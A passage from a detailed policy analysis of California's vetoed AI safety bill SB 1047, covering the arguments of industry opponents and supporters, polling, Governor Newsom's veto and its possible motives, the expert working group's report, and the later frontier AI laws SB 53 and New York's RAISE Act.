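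These letters let industry groups present their position as that of senior Democrats in the governor's own party. The NetChoice coalition quoted the eight members, the U.S. Chamber cited Lofgren and Khanna, and OpenAI cited Lofgren and Pelosi. The members had in turn relied on academics. The congressional letter and Pelosi's statement both cited Li's op-ed prominently, according to a report quoted by Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose account of the fight comes from anonymous supporters of the bill. This resembles what Wei and colleagues call academic capture, although none of this shows that Li wrote at the industry's request.

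### OpenAI's letter and Wiener's reply

OpenAI (2024) announced its opposition on 21 August, the day Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the company supported the aim of safe development but that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. He argued that weapons risks were a matter of national security, that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them, and that a state competing for the few available experts would spread them too thinly. Kwon also predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. He still saw a role for states in matters such as biased hiring, deepfakes and the construction of data centres.

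Kwon listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. As he described them, they would have backed the federal AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education. None of these measures would have required developers to test a model before releasing it, so OpenAI was asking California to wait for federal rules that the three bills did not contain.

Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue but doubted that it would, and said that by OpenAI's reasoning California would never have passed its data privacy law. His claim that OpenAI criticised no provision was nearly right, since Kwon's letter objected to state officials overseeing safety protocols but not to what the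 protocols had to contain. But Wiener overstated OpenAI's support when he added that it had acknowledged the core provisions as "reasonable and implementable". Kwon had said only that the company supported "the intent behind some of its provisions".

### Claims that misread the bill

Y Combinator's letter warned that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". At the time, the bill required developers to certify certain facts about their models under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so an honest mistake about a model's risks would not have been a crime. Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, conceded in writing to Wiener on 2 August that the senator was "generally correct" about this.

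Andreessen Horowitz (2024) then made a better argument, that executives would have to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of harms that nobody could measure. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, as companies do in financial disclosures, and the state would learn very little from the certificates. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty, so the objection no longer applied. By then the prison claim had been circulating among founders for about two months.

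Li and Lofgren both argued that the "kill switch", a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, would destroy open-source development. Lofgren wrote that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model if its developer "could pull the plug at any time". But businesses already build on closed models under that condition, because the developer runs the model on its own servers and can cut off a customer. The fear makes more sense for open models, which customers run themselves, but the bill did not require developers to be able to shut down copies they no longer controlled. Andreessen Horowitz found a real gap in the July wording, which arguably limited the duty for modified copies but not for the original model. The enrolled bill limited it for both.

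The opposition's claims about which companies the bill would cover were often wrong. Y Combinator suggested that courts could apply it to Google's search algorithm or a social media feed. In Midha's interview, the Andreessen Horowitz interviewer said that the bill would have treated an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s as a national security threat. That claim confuses a computer's speed with the total number of operations used to train a model. The firm wrote in its own letter that the iPhone 14 performs 15.8 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the phone would need about 200,000 years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

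Ramaswamy also wrote that three existing models already exceeded a threshold in the bill. He meant the lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which applied only to fine-tuning a covered model. Companies had trained all three from scratch, and no covered model yet existed. He based his claim that many start-ups had passed the $100 million mark on how much they had raised from investors, but the bill counted what a company spent on computing power to train one model.

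Midha predicted that the law would reach smaller companies as computing became cheaper and algorithms more efficient, but both trends would have taken some models out of its scope. The bill covered only models that passed both of its thresholds, so a model would have been exempt if cheaper computing lowered its training cost enough or a more efficient algorithm needed few enough operations. The better objection was that companies would keep training larger models and spending more on them. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) mentions more than 4,200 California AI start-ups, but hardly any could have paid for a training run large enough to be covered.

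SB 1047 could have applied to a few start-ups. Wiener repeatedly said that it did not apply to any, but the professors who supported the bill were more accurate when they wrote that the cost was out of reach "for all but the largest startups". The NetChoice coalition also had a fair point about the cost test. Large customers negotiate discounts and special terms for cloud computing, so companies near the threshold might have struggled to work out the "average market prices" that the bill used.

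Y Combinator wrote that companies outside California would be free of the bill's burdens, which would give California companies a "massive incentive" to leave. Wiener replied that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. He dismissed rival technology centres, saying "Miami and Austin are not a thing," and argued that nobody would abandon the world's fifth-largest economy over a safety test.

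Ramaswamy pointed out that the bill did not say this. It had no clause limiting it to companies that did business in the state, and courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders, so he concluded that developers could avoid the bill by moving. That might have worked for a company that trained its model elsewhere and never offered it to Californians, but a company that kept selling in California would have had a much weaker case. In the same letter he argued that the bill placed "tremendous" burdens on interstate commerce, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it would not bind companies in other states.

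Little evidence supported the predictions of an exodus. Ramaswamy noted that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023 and that Tesla had moved its headquarters to Texas, but those events predated the bill. Lofgren more plausibly suggested that developers might keep some models out of California, as Meta had just done with an advanced model in Europe. Andreessen Horowitz also cited Apple's delay of AI features in Europe, though Apple blamed a competition law. Wiener answered that technology companies had also said California's 2018 privacy law would drive them away. Gandhi's *Setting the Record Straight* quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley scholar of regional economies, who expected reasonable rules to strengthen Silicon Valley.

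### Objections that survived

The strongest objection to the bill concerned companies that publish their models' weights. A developer had to take reasonable care that its model did not cause or help cause a critical harm, and that duty extended to some versions modified by other people. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and block it. Once a company has published the weights, others can remove the model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning, and the company cannot take the model back. A cautious legal department might therefore advise against releasing the weights. Much of the harm would fall on start-ups and universities, which use powerful models they could never afford to train. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made this case for small businesses in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024).

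The August amendments reduced the problem but did not remove it. Anyone who fine-tuned a model on a large enough scale would have taken on a developer's duties for the result, but the original company would still have had to consider what smaller modifications could do. If its tests showed that an ordinary user could turn the model into a tool for mass killing, it could hardly have claimed to have taken reasonable care if it published the weights. Supporters regarded preventing such a release as the purpose of the law. "Death knell" was an exaggeration, because the rule would have affected only models that were larger than any that existed in mid-2024 and that posed an unreasonable risk.

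Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that the law would have little effect on anyone trying to build a weapon, because a developer in another state could publish the same kind of model and Californians could download it. They preferred federal controls on the physical materials that weapons require. Their position had some official support, as the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, had advised the government in July to monitor open models but not restrict them.

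Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the data company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. By late 2026, the best open models were Chinese. His worry about American competitiveness was sound, but SB 1047 cannot have caused the Chinese lead because it never took effect.

Opponents argued that the bill would hold developers responsible for other people's misuse of their models. The NetChoice coalition said the bill's "fundamental problem" was that it regulated the development of models and not their misuse. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and compared the bill to blaming a car maker for every accident caused by a driver who had modified the car. The eight members of Congress wrote that developers could not "completely control what end users do with their products".

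R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* complained that an early draft would make a developer guarantee that nobody could misuse its model. By August the bill required only reasonable care. Ramaswamy warned that it would still add liability, because California courts often bar negligence claims for purely economic loss when a contract governs the relationship. That rule gives a developer little protection when people die, or when the victims never signed a contract with the developer.

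Wiener also misdescribed the bill when he told the investors that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred. The text at that point allowed fines before any harm, one of the features Anthropic later got removed.

The two sides also disagreed about whom the law should hold responsible. Opponents wanted to punish the person who causes the harm, and the law already makes it a crime to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Supporters answered that California law will not deter a terrorist group that adapts a model, whereas the company that trained the model can test it beforehand. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, thought the industry was reacting to something unfamiliar, and told CalMatters that "liability is alien to tech".

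Opponents also argued that there was too little evidence for the bill. Lofgren wrote that AI safety science was "still in its infancy" and that no standard test could reliably show whether a model was capable of causing critical harm. The NetChoice coalition observed that nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. It also cited a study that found that language models cannot acquire new skills on their own. That finding concerns machines that escape human control and has little bearing on whether a person could use a model to help build a weapon.

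Lofgren made one mistake about the bill's text when she wrote that it required companies to follow guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not yet issued. Gandhi replied that the bill did not require this and that NIST had published draft guidance in July.

Wiener based his case for the risk on reports from developers and biologists. OpenAI and Anthropic had both named biological and chemical weapons as potential dangers of their models. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, expected advanced models to be able to create new pathogens soon. An expert who had tested one model for biological weapons work said that such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" in a year. This evidence supported concern about what models might become able to do, but it did not show that a model had yet helped anyone carry out an attack.

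Neither side could have produced direct evidence, because the bill applied to models that nobody had yet trained. Whether that counted for or against the bill depended on how one thinks governments should act under uncertainty. Lofgren wanted demonstrated harm and reliable tests first, while Wiener thought a legislature that waited for settled standards would never act. Her point about testing was harder to answer than her point about harm, because requiring developers to assess a model does little good if the assessments are unreliable. Anthropic had raised a similar concern. Large developers were in a weaker position to make this argument, because they had already voluntarily committed to running such tests, both to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul.

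Some critics added that the bill distracted lawmakers from harms AI was already causing. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, a group founded by former Google ethics researchers, wanted them to deal with discrimination and facial recognition instead. Wiener listed nine other AI bills before the legislature, most of them on deepfakes, discrimination or the labelling of AI content. Supporters of SB 1047 could reply that companies making this argument had fought those bills too. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all lobbied against a bill on discriminatory AI, which its author shelved after a committee narrowed it.

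### The supporters

The bill's best-known supporters were Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI. They wrote to state leaders on 7 August with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill the "bare minimum" because it required no licence, let companies assess their own risks and did not make them automatically liable for a disaster. They said AI faced fewer rules than sandwich shops. In response to the charge that the risks were science fiction, they argued that if the risks were imaginary, companies should not mind being accountable for them.

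Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have been covered by the law if it trained a large enough model, endorsed the bill on X in late August but called the decision "a tough call". The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also asked Newsom to sign it. The union's letter was mostly about AI copying its members' voices, which the bill did not address. More than a hundred actors later signed another letter supporting the bill. ParentsTogether Action (2024), a family advocacy group, wrote that parents were tired of cleaning up after new technologies.

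On 9 September at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter to Newsom supporting the bill. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year, had earlier said that in 2022 Microsoft released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the required approval. He thought the bill would have prevented the release or led an employee to report it at once. The technology companies attacked much of the bill but said almost nothing about its whistleblower protections.

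### Who was capturing whom

Each coalition presented itself as defending ordinary people against large companies. Midha argued that the biggest companies had "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" who could shape the bill's definitions while small developers struggled to comply. He called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", which fits Stigler's older sense of the term.

The companies that were supposed to benefit from the bill mostly opposed it. When Transformer surveyed their positions in the summer, no large technology company had publicly supported it. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed it after the August amendments. These companies had far more information about compliance costs than Midha did, though they may have misjudged their own interests. The bill's thresholds also exempted most of the small developers he wanted to protect.

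Lofgren and Eshoo made a more careful version of the charge in their letter of 19 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats. They argued that if a law regulates only a few companies, those companies will have the strongest reason to influence it. Anthropic's success in changing the bill fits that concern, but the changes it won mostly eased the burden on developers of covered models and did not raise costs for their smaller competitors. Lofgren and Eshoo also wanted small companies to be able to "safely comply with the same requirements as large firms", although other opponents said that such requirements would ruin small companies.

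Supporters accused the opposition of capture in the newer sense, in which an industry gets weak rules or none. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator claimed to speak for small companies, but both owned stakes in OpenAI, and Andreessen Horowitz had investments in nearly 100 AI developers. Astral Codex Ten reported that Li had founded an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, and that neither her op-ed nor the members of Congress who cited it mentioned this. Opponents pointed to conflicts of interest among supporters. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety helped draft the bill, advised xAI and held shares in another AI company. The blog reported that he gave up about $20 million in shares after critics attacked him over them.

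These interests are a reason to check people's claims, but they do not show who was right. Martin Casado, an Andreessen Horowitz partner who had campaigned hard against the bill, acknowledged his own interest in December 2024. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" he told Fortune (2024), adding that he was tired of investors leading the debate on regulation.

### The polls

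Both sides also claimed public support, and poll results varied with the sponsor and the wording. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned a survey in which 77% of likely California voters favoured requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. Few people would oppose such a requirement if they heard nothing about the cost.

A California Chamber of Commerce poll found the opposite, with 46% against the bill and 28% in favour. Its question described a new state agency, heavy fines on small start-ups and warnings that companies would take jobs out of California. The poll in effect asked respondents about the opposition's case, including claims about start-ups that were mostly wrong.

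Supporters then agreed on neutral wording with some of the bill's critics and ran another poll. It found 62% in favour and 25% against, with majorities among Democrats, Republicans and technology workers, according to Astral Codex Ten. Support was 15 points lower than in the sponsor's poll. This is the most informative of the three polls because people who disagreed about the bill had accepted the question. But few respondents can have known the bill well, and one poll cannot show how many would have changed their minds after a long campaign or cared enough about the issue to base their vote on it.

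## The veto and the explanations offered for it

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted much of Senator Wiener's case. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that AI needed safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences.

Newsom also rejected the argument, made by OpenAI and Representative Lofgren, that California should leave the matter to Washington. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, especially if Congress did nothing, provided it was based on evidence and science. This position left him free to sign a different state law.

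### The claim about small models

Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill did have this gap, since its fixed $100 million threshold would have exempted a cheap model, however dangerous.

The experts Newsom appointed after the veto shared some of this concern. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small developers can build influential and potentially risky models. They advised against using training compute as the only test, but thought it could serve as an easy first filter for models that deserve closer scrutiny. SB 1047 used compute in much the same way, since a developer above the thresholds would then have had to test what its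 model could do.

A gap in a bill is normally a reason to broaden the bill or pass a second one. The veto left both large and small models unregulated, and Newsom offered no evidence that a partial law would have made the public less careful than no law.

A broader bill would not have satisfied most opponents either. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had complained of SB 1047's "vast scope". In a veto request published by CCIA (2024), a business coalition objected to regulating the technology itself, to high compliance costs and to liability for other people's misuse. Covering small models would have worsened all three problems. Some critics wanted lawmakers to do more about deepfakes or discrimination, but those were different harms, and few opponents asked for safety tests on smaller models.

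Newsom's own remarks and later actions also make it hard to believe that he rejected SB 1047 mainly for being too narrow. Twelve days before the veto, he told a conference that he worried about the bill's "chilling effect" on AI development, as Bloomberg (2024) reported. Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill who writes the blog thezvi, argued that a more comprehensive bill would have been even more likely to be vetoed. He found only one commentator, the policy writer Dean Ball, who took even part of the veto message at face value. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that also dealt with the developers of frontier models.

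### The claim about deployment

Newsom also objected that SB 1047's requirements did not depend on whether a company used a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He said the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. News coverage gave the example of small models that handle medical records while large ones answer customer-service questions.

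The bill did ignore these factors, which would be a serious flaw for harms that come from where software is used, such as misjudging patients in a hospital. But SB 1047 was about harms that come from what a model can do. For example, someone could ask a general chatbot for help with a biological weapon in an ordinary setting.

The remark about basic functions was misleading. The bill placed its safety duties on the developer, regardless of how customers later used the model. A shop that used a covered model to answer emails would have had no such duties.

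Rules based on use could also reach far more businesses. Ball noted that an earlier order from Newsom had already led the state to require would-be contractors to document all their uses of generative AI, and he feared that similar rules would spread across the economy. Mowshowitz expected the result to resemble the European Union's AI Act. Both thought that companies celebrating the veto might come to prefer SB 1047 to such rules.

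### The claim about evidence

In the message, Newsom also faulted SB 1047 for lacking "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He did not define the phrase, but presumably meant a study of how quickly AI's abilities were growing and in what direction. He pointed to work already under way at the federal AI Safety Institute and in his own agencies.

This was the most defensible of his objections, because tests for dangerous abilities were still unreliable in 2024. But it conflicted with his statement that California could not wait for a catastrophe. A government that acts before a disaster has to rely partly on forecasts. Bommasani and colleagues accepted this and counted simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past technologies as evidence. They noted that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They also favoured laws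 that generate evidence, as SB 1047's testing and reporting duties would have.

Their report found that the evidence of risk had grown since the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic added stronger safeguards to its new model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. These were the companies' own assessments, and Newsom could not have known of them in September 2024, but they suggest that Wiener was right about where the technology was heading.

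### Wiener's reply

Wiener responded the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office. He said the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and called the risks urgent while urging caution. He described any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis as "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. That argument was weaker than it sounded, because other eminent researchers had opposed the bill, and the disagreement was partly about what the evidence showed.

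Wiener's complaint about timing is harder to dismiss. He said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while he could still amend the bill, and he told KQED's *California Blinks* that Newsom's office had not engaged with his as the bill went through the legislature. When Newsom vetoed a bill on driverless trucks that same weekend, he wrote that he had offered several amendments and that the other side had not accepted them. His message on SB 1047 mentions no such offer. Wiener had repeatedly rewritten the bill for other critics, so if Newsom wanted it to cover smaller models or particular uses, he could have asked.

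### Five explanations of the decision

Newsom may simply have agreed with the bill's opponents. He had long been wary of regulating technology. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, his interest in government began partly with a rule that made him install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop, and he complained in his 2013 book *Citizenville* that government adopted new technology too slowly. His veto message also resembled a letter from eight House Democrats, quoted by Roll Call. The Democrats wrote that methods for managing AI risk were "still in their infancy", while Newsom called the technology itself "still in its infancy". Both contrasted speculative dangers with demonstrable ones. The resemblance does not show whether the letter persuaded him or only supplied language for a decision he had already made.

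The evidence that Newsom feared for California's economy is more direct. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said at the September conference, and he opened his veto message by noting that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The state budget depends heavily on income tax from technology workers and investors, as Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told Politico (White and Korte, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, 2024). Newsom cited a $44.9 billion budget shortfall when he rejected unrelated bills that year (California State Senate, *Governor's Vetoes*, 2024), but he did not mention the budget in his message on SB 1047 and never estimated what the bill would cost the state. His remarks do not show that the bill would have driven companies away.

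Critics of the veto blamed donors and lobbyists. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall attempt. One of them, the investor Ron Conway, later fought SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and Newsom confidant, according to Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. Newsom said that the decision on a bill like this one "depends on who the last person on the call was". Taken literally, that means he was still open to persuasion in mid-September, although White and Korte called the veto one of his least surprising moves of the year.

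Opponents had access to the governor, but there is no public record of what Conway or Kinney told him or whether it changed his mind. The donations came years before the bill existed. Conway had also supported Wiener, who wrote the bill anyway. Newsom sometimes went against the industry. In 2024 he signed a law limiting "addictive" social media feeds for children over the objections of two technology trade groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress. In 2022 he signed a children's online privacy law, which NetChoice then sued to block.

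Nancy Pelosi and the other Democrats in Congress who opposed the bill made a veto politically safer, because Newsom could reject a bill from his own party's legislators and still side with some of the party's best-known figures. Pelosi, who is close to him, praised him publicly less than an hour after the veto. But their opposition doesn't explain why he wanted a veto. Zoe Lofgren, another of these Democrats, had also lobbied the Assembly's speaker and other state lawmakers, and the Assembly still passed the bill.

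The last explanation is that Newsom wanted to run for president and needed to avoid angering rich donors. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who had worked for Wiener, told Politico that losing technology donors would be "a scary thing" for someone planning a campaign. This is plausible but nearly impossible to test, because ambition could also have been a reason to sign. A YouGov poll found that nearly 80% of voters nationally supported the bill (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*), and a future candidate might have wanted credit for it. Newsom's presidential hopes were also on hold that autumn because Kamala Harris was the Democratic nominee.

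Fear for the economy is the best supported of the five explanations, because Newsom expressed it in public before the veto and had made similar arguments about driverless trucks. It is also the hardest to separate from lobbying, because much of what he heard about the bill's economic effects came from companies and investors with money at stake, and he had no independent forecast to check it against. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested to KQED that officials who could not predict the effects themselves may have seen a veto as the safer choice. If so, the industry could have secured the veto by making Newsom doubt the bill, without having to buy his decision.

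### Why the governor was the easier target

To defeat the bill in its final votes, opponents would have had to persuade eight of its 48 supporters in the Assembly, or ten of its 30 in the Senate, to withdraw their support. After that, they needed only Governor Newsom to veto it, and he had about a month to decide and did not have to hold a hearing. White and Korte report that critics placed more of their hopes in Newsom with each vote they lost.

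Newsom also had different concerns from most legislators. He was responsible for the whole state's budget and had courted technology companies for years, while most legislators represented districts with no large AI developer. He also vetoed bills routinely, blocking about 16% of the roughly 1,200 that the legislature passed in 2024, according to CalMatters.

Legislators may also have cared less about the bill than the wide margins suggested. The American Prospect (2023) argued in an article on California's unused override power that when the governor has the last word, lawmakers can vote for a popular measure and then lament its defeat. Its reporter, who had covered the state's politics for more than a decade, had never seen an outside group even call for an override.

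California's legislature had not overridden a veto in over 40 years, and SB 1047 was a poor candidate for an override. Its supporters would have needed six more Assembly votes from members who had opposed the bill or not voted. The legislature had finished its session on 31 August, so members would have had to return during an election campaign to defy a governor of their own party. Wiener did not publicly seek an override. He said he would work with the governor's experts the following year, and lawmakers whose bills are vetoed usually try again in the next session.

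### The working group and its report

Newsom named those experts on the day of the veto. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) lists Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They were to help the state develop "workable guardrails" based on the kind of trajectory analysis that Newsom had found missing from the bill.

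Supporters of SB 1047 objected to Li, who had campaigned against it and whose start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, one of the bill's sponsors, doubted that the group would produce "anything meaningful". Li replied that it would make little sense to write safeguards without the people building AI, and that the leaders of the biggest technology companies had conflicts of interest too.

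The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and released the final report on 17 June. Its outside reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had supported SB 1047, and Ion Stoica, who had opposed it. The report took no position on any particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose what they know about their models and outsiders can check it.

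Bommasani and colleagues wanted companies to disclose more about their training data, safety and security practices, pre-release testing, and the effects of their models in use. They cited an index of 14 major developers, whose average transparency score in 2024 was 31% on efforts to reduce risk and 15% on the effects of models in use. They also wanted legal protection for independent researchers, because many companies use their terms of service to prohibit safety research and threaten to ban or sue those who do it.

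Several of these ideas had counterparts in the bill Newsom vetoed.

| Subject | The 2025 report | SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Companies disclose them publicly | Developers publish a redacted safety protocol |
| Outside checks | Independent researchers can test models without fear of legal action | Developers hire an auditor every year |
| Whistleblowers | Lawmakers consider protecting reports of risky conduct that breaks no law | Employees can report an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if no law is broken |
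| Accidents | Developers must report a narrow set of harms at first, and users may report too | Developers report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Which models to cover | Lawmakers do not rely on training compute alone and can replace the measure | Computing and cost thresholds, of which an agency can update only the first |
| Dangerous models | No call for a ban on release | Developers may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |

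The report supported public disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, so Olle's doubts proved too pessimistic. But none of its eight principles called for a shutdown capability or a new liability standard, two of the features the industry had fought hardest. When Newsom signed SB 53 that September, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) said the new law built on the report's recommendations.

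## The frontier AI laws that states passed after the veto

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Senator Wiener's second bill on frontier AI. New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. California added SB 813, a law on independent auditors, in September 2026. Some of SB 1047's duties are now law in at least one of these states, but the rest have not been enacted anywhere.

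### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 divides developers into two tiers. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. SB 1047 used the cost of training rather than revenue, and the change favours young companies with rich investors. A start-up with no sales that spent $300 million on a training run of that size would have been subject to all of SB 1047's duties for developers, but faces only the lighter tier of duties under SB 53.

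The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" on ten topics. The topics include how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights. When the developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. A smaller frontier developer publishes only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

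These duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The property damage threshold is twice the one in SB 1047.

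SB 53 sets no safety standard and does not forbid companies from releasing dangerous models. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. The main pressure to promise more is publicity, since anyone can read a company's framework and compare it with a rival's.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty section applies only to large developers, so smaller ones do not face this fine if they fail to report incidents, though they are required to. But SB 53 is stricter in one respect than the bill Newsom vetoed, because the state can fine a large developer for not publishing its safety plan even if nobody is harmed or endangered.

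### What the industry won in SB 53

The state Senate passed an early version 37 to 0 in May 2025. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes that followed between July and September "to address opposition concerns". Among other things, the amendments:

- dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030;
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
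- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- took away the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

The amendments also barred California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models. Parts of the industry wanted Congress to put the same restriction on states.

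Anthropic did especially well under SB 53. Five of the fifteen changes it requested in July 2024 did not appear in SB 1047's final text. SB 53 includes four of them: it does not require operators of computing clusters to check their customers, it leaves contractors out of the whistleblower rules, it allows 15 days to report most incidents, and it exempts lawful federal activity while omitting the clause on "other grave harms". It only partly adopts the fifth, a narrower list of concerns that whistleblowers may raise. SB 53 is also weaker than Anthropic's 2024 proposal, which included liability for catastrophes.

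SB 1047 would also have extended whistleblower protections to all of a developer's employees, but SB 53 covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments that narrowed this coverage. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation, but not those who report a danger that breaks no rule.

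### How companies acted on SB 53

Anthropic was the only frontier developer among the bill's registered supporters. It told the legislature that the bill relied on disclosure and avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also said the leading companies already did most of what the bill required, but might cut back their safety work to compete if there were no law. The bill therefore required little additional work from Anthropic and would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by disclosing less.

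The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for a "possible paperwork error" and wanted 60 days to correct violations. They also complained that the bill regulated small developers of powerful models too lightly, although opponents of SB 1047 had warned the year before that it would crush small developers. Newsom's expert group had also warned against thresholds based on a company's size, but a law without them would have covered more start-ups.

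None of these remaining requests succeeded. The groups were commenting on the 5 September text, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records no later amendment. The Assembly passed that text 59 to 7, and the Senate accepted it 29 to 8.

In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state requirements once it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code and was already working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so it could have met the condition immediately.

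Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, argued that states lack the security expertise and access to sensitive information needed for serious testing. That is probably right, but SB 53 does not require California to test anything. The final law includes a small part of what he requested. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal standard for incident reporting if that standard is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A company that chooses to follow the federal standard and then violates it also violates state law. The law does not let companies follow European rules instead, and it allows no substitute for its safety framework requirements.

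Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, is not on the committee's list of opponents of SB 53, and neither are Google and OpenAI. Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it. Companies could still let their trade associations oppose the bill for them, as some had with SB 1047 in 2024.

In 2025, as part of its court fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI also subpoenaed several advocacy groups, including Encode, a sponsor of both SB 1047 and SB 53. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said in October that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home while SB 53 was before the legislature, and that OpenAI had demanded his private messages about the bill. He called this intimidation. Jason Kwon of OpenAI replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case, that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics, and that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Calvin said that Musk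 did not fund Encode. The brief gave OpenAI a reason to ask about funding, but it does not obviously explain a demand for messages about a state bill.

### New York's RAISE Act, before and after the rewrite

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that was closer to SB 1047. The bill, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, would have barred companies from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and tied coverage to computing costs of more than $100 million.

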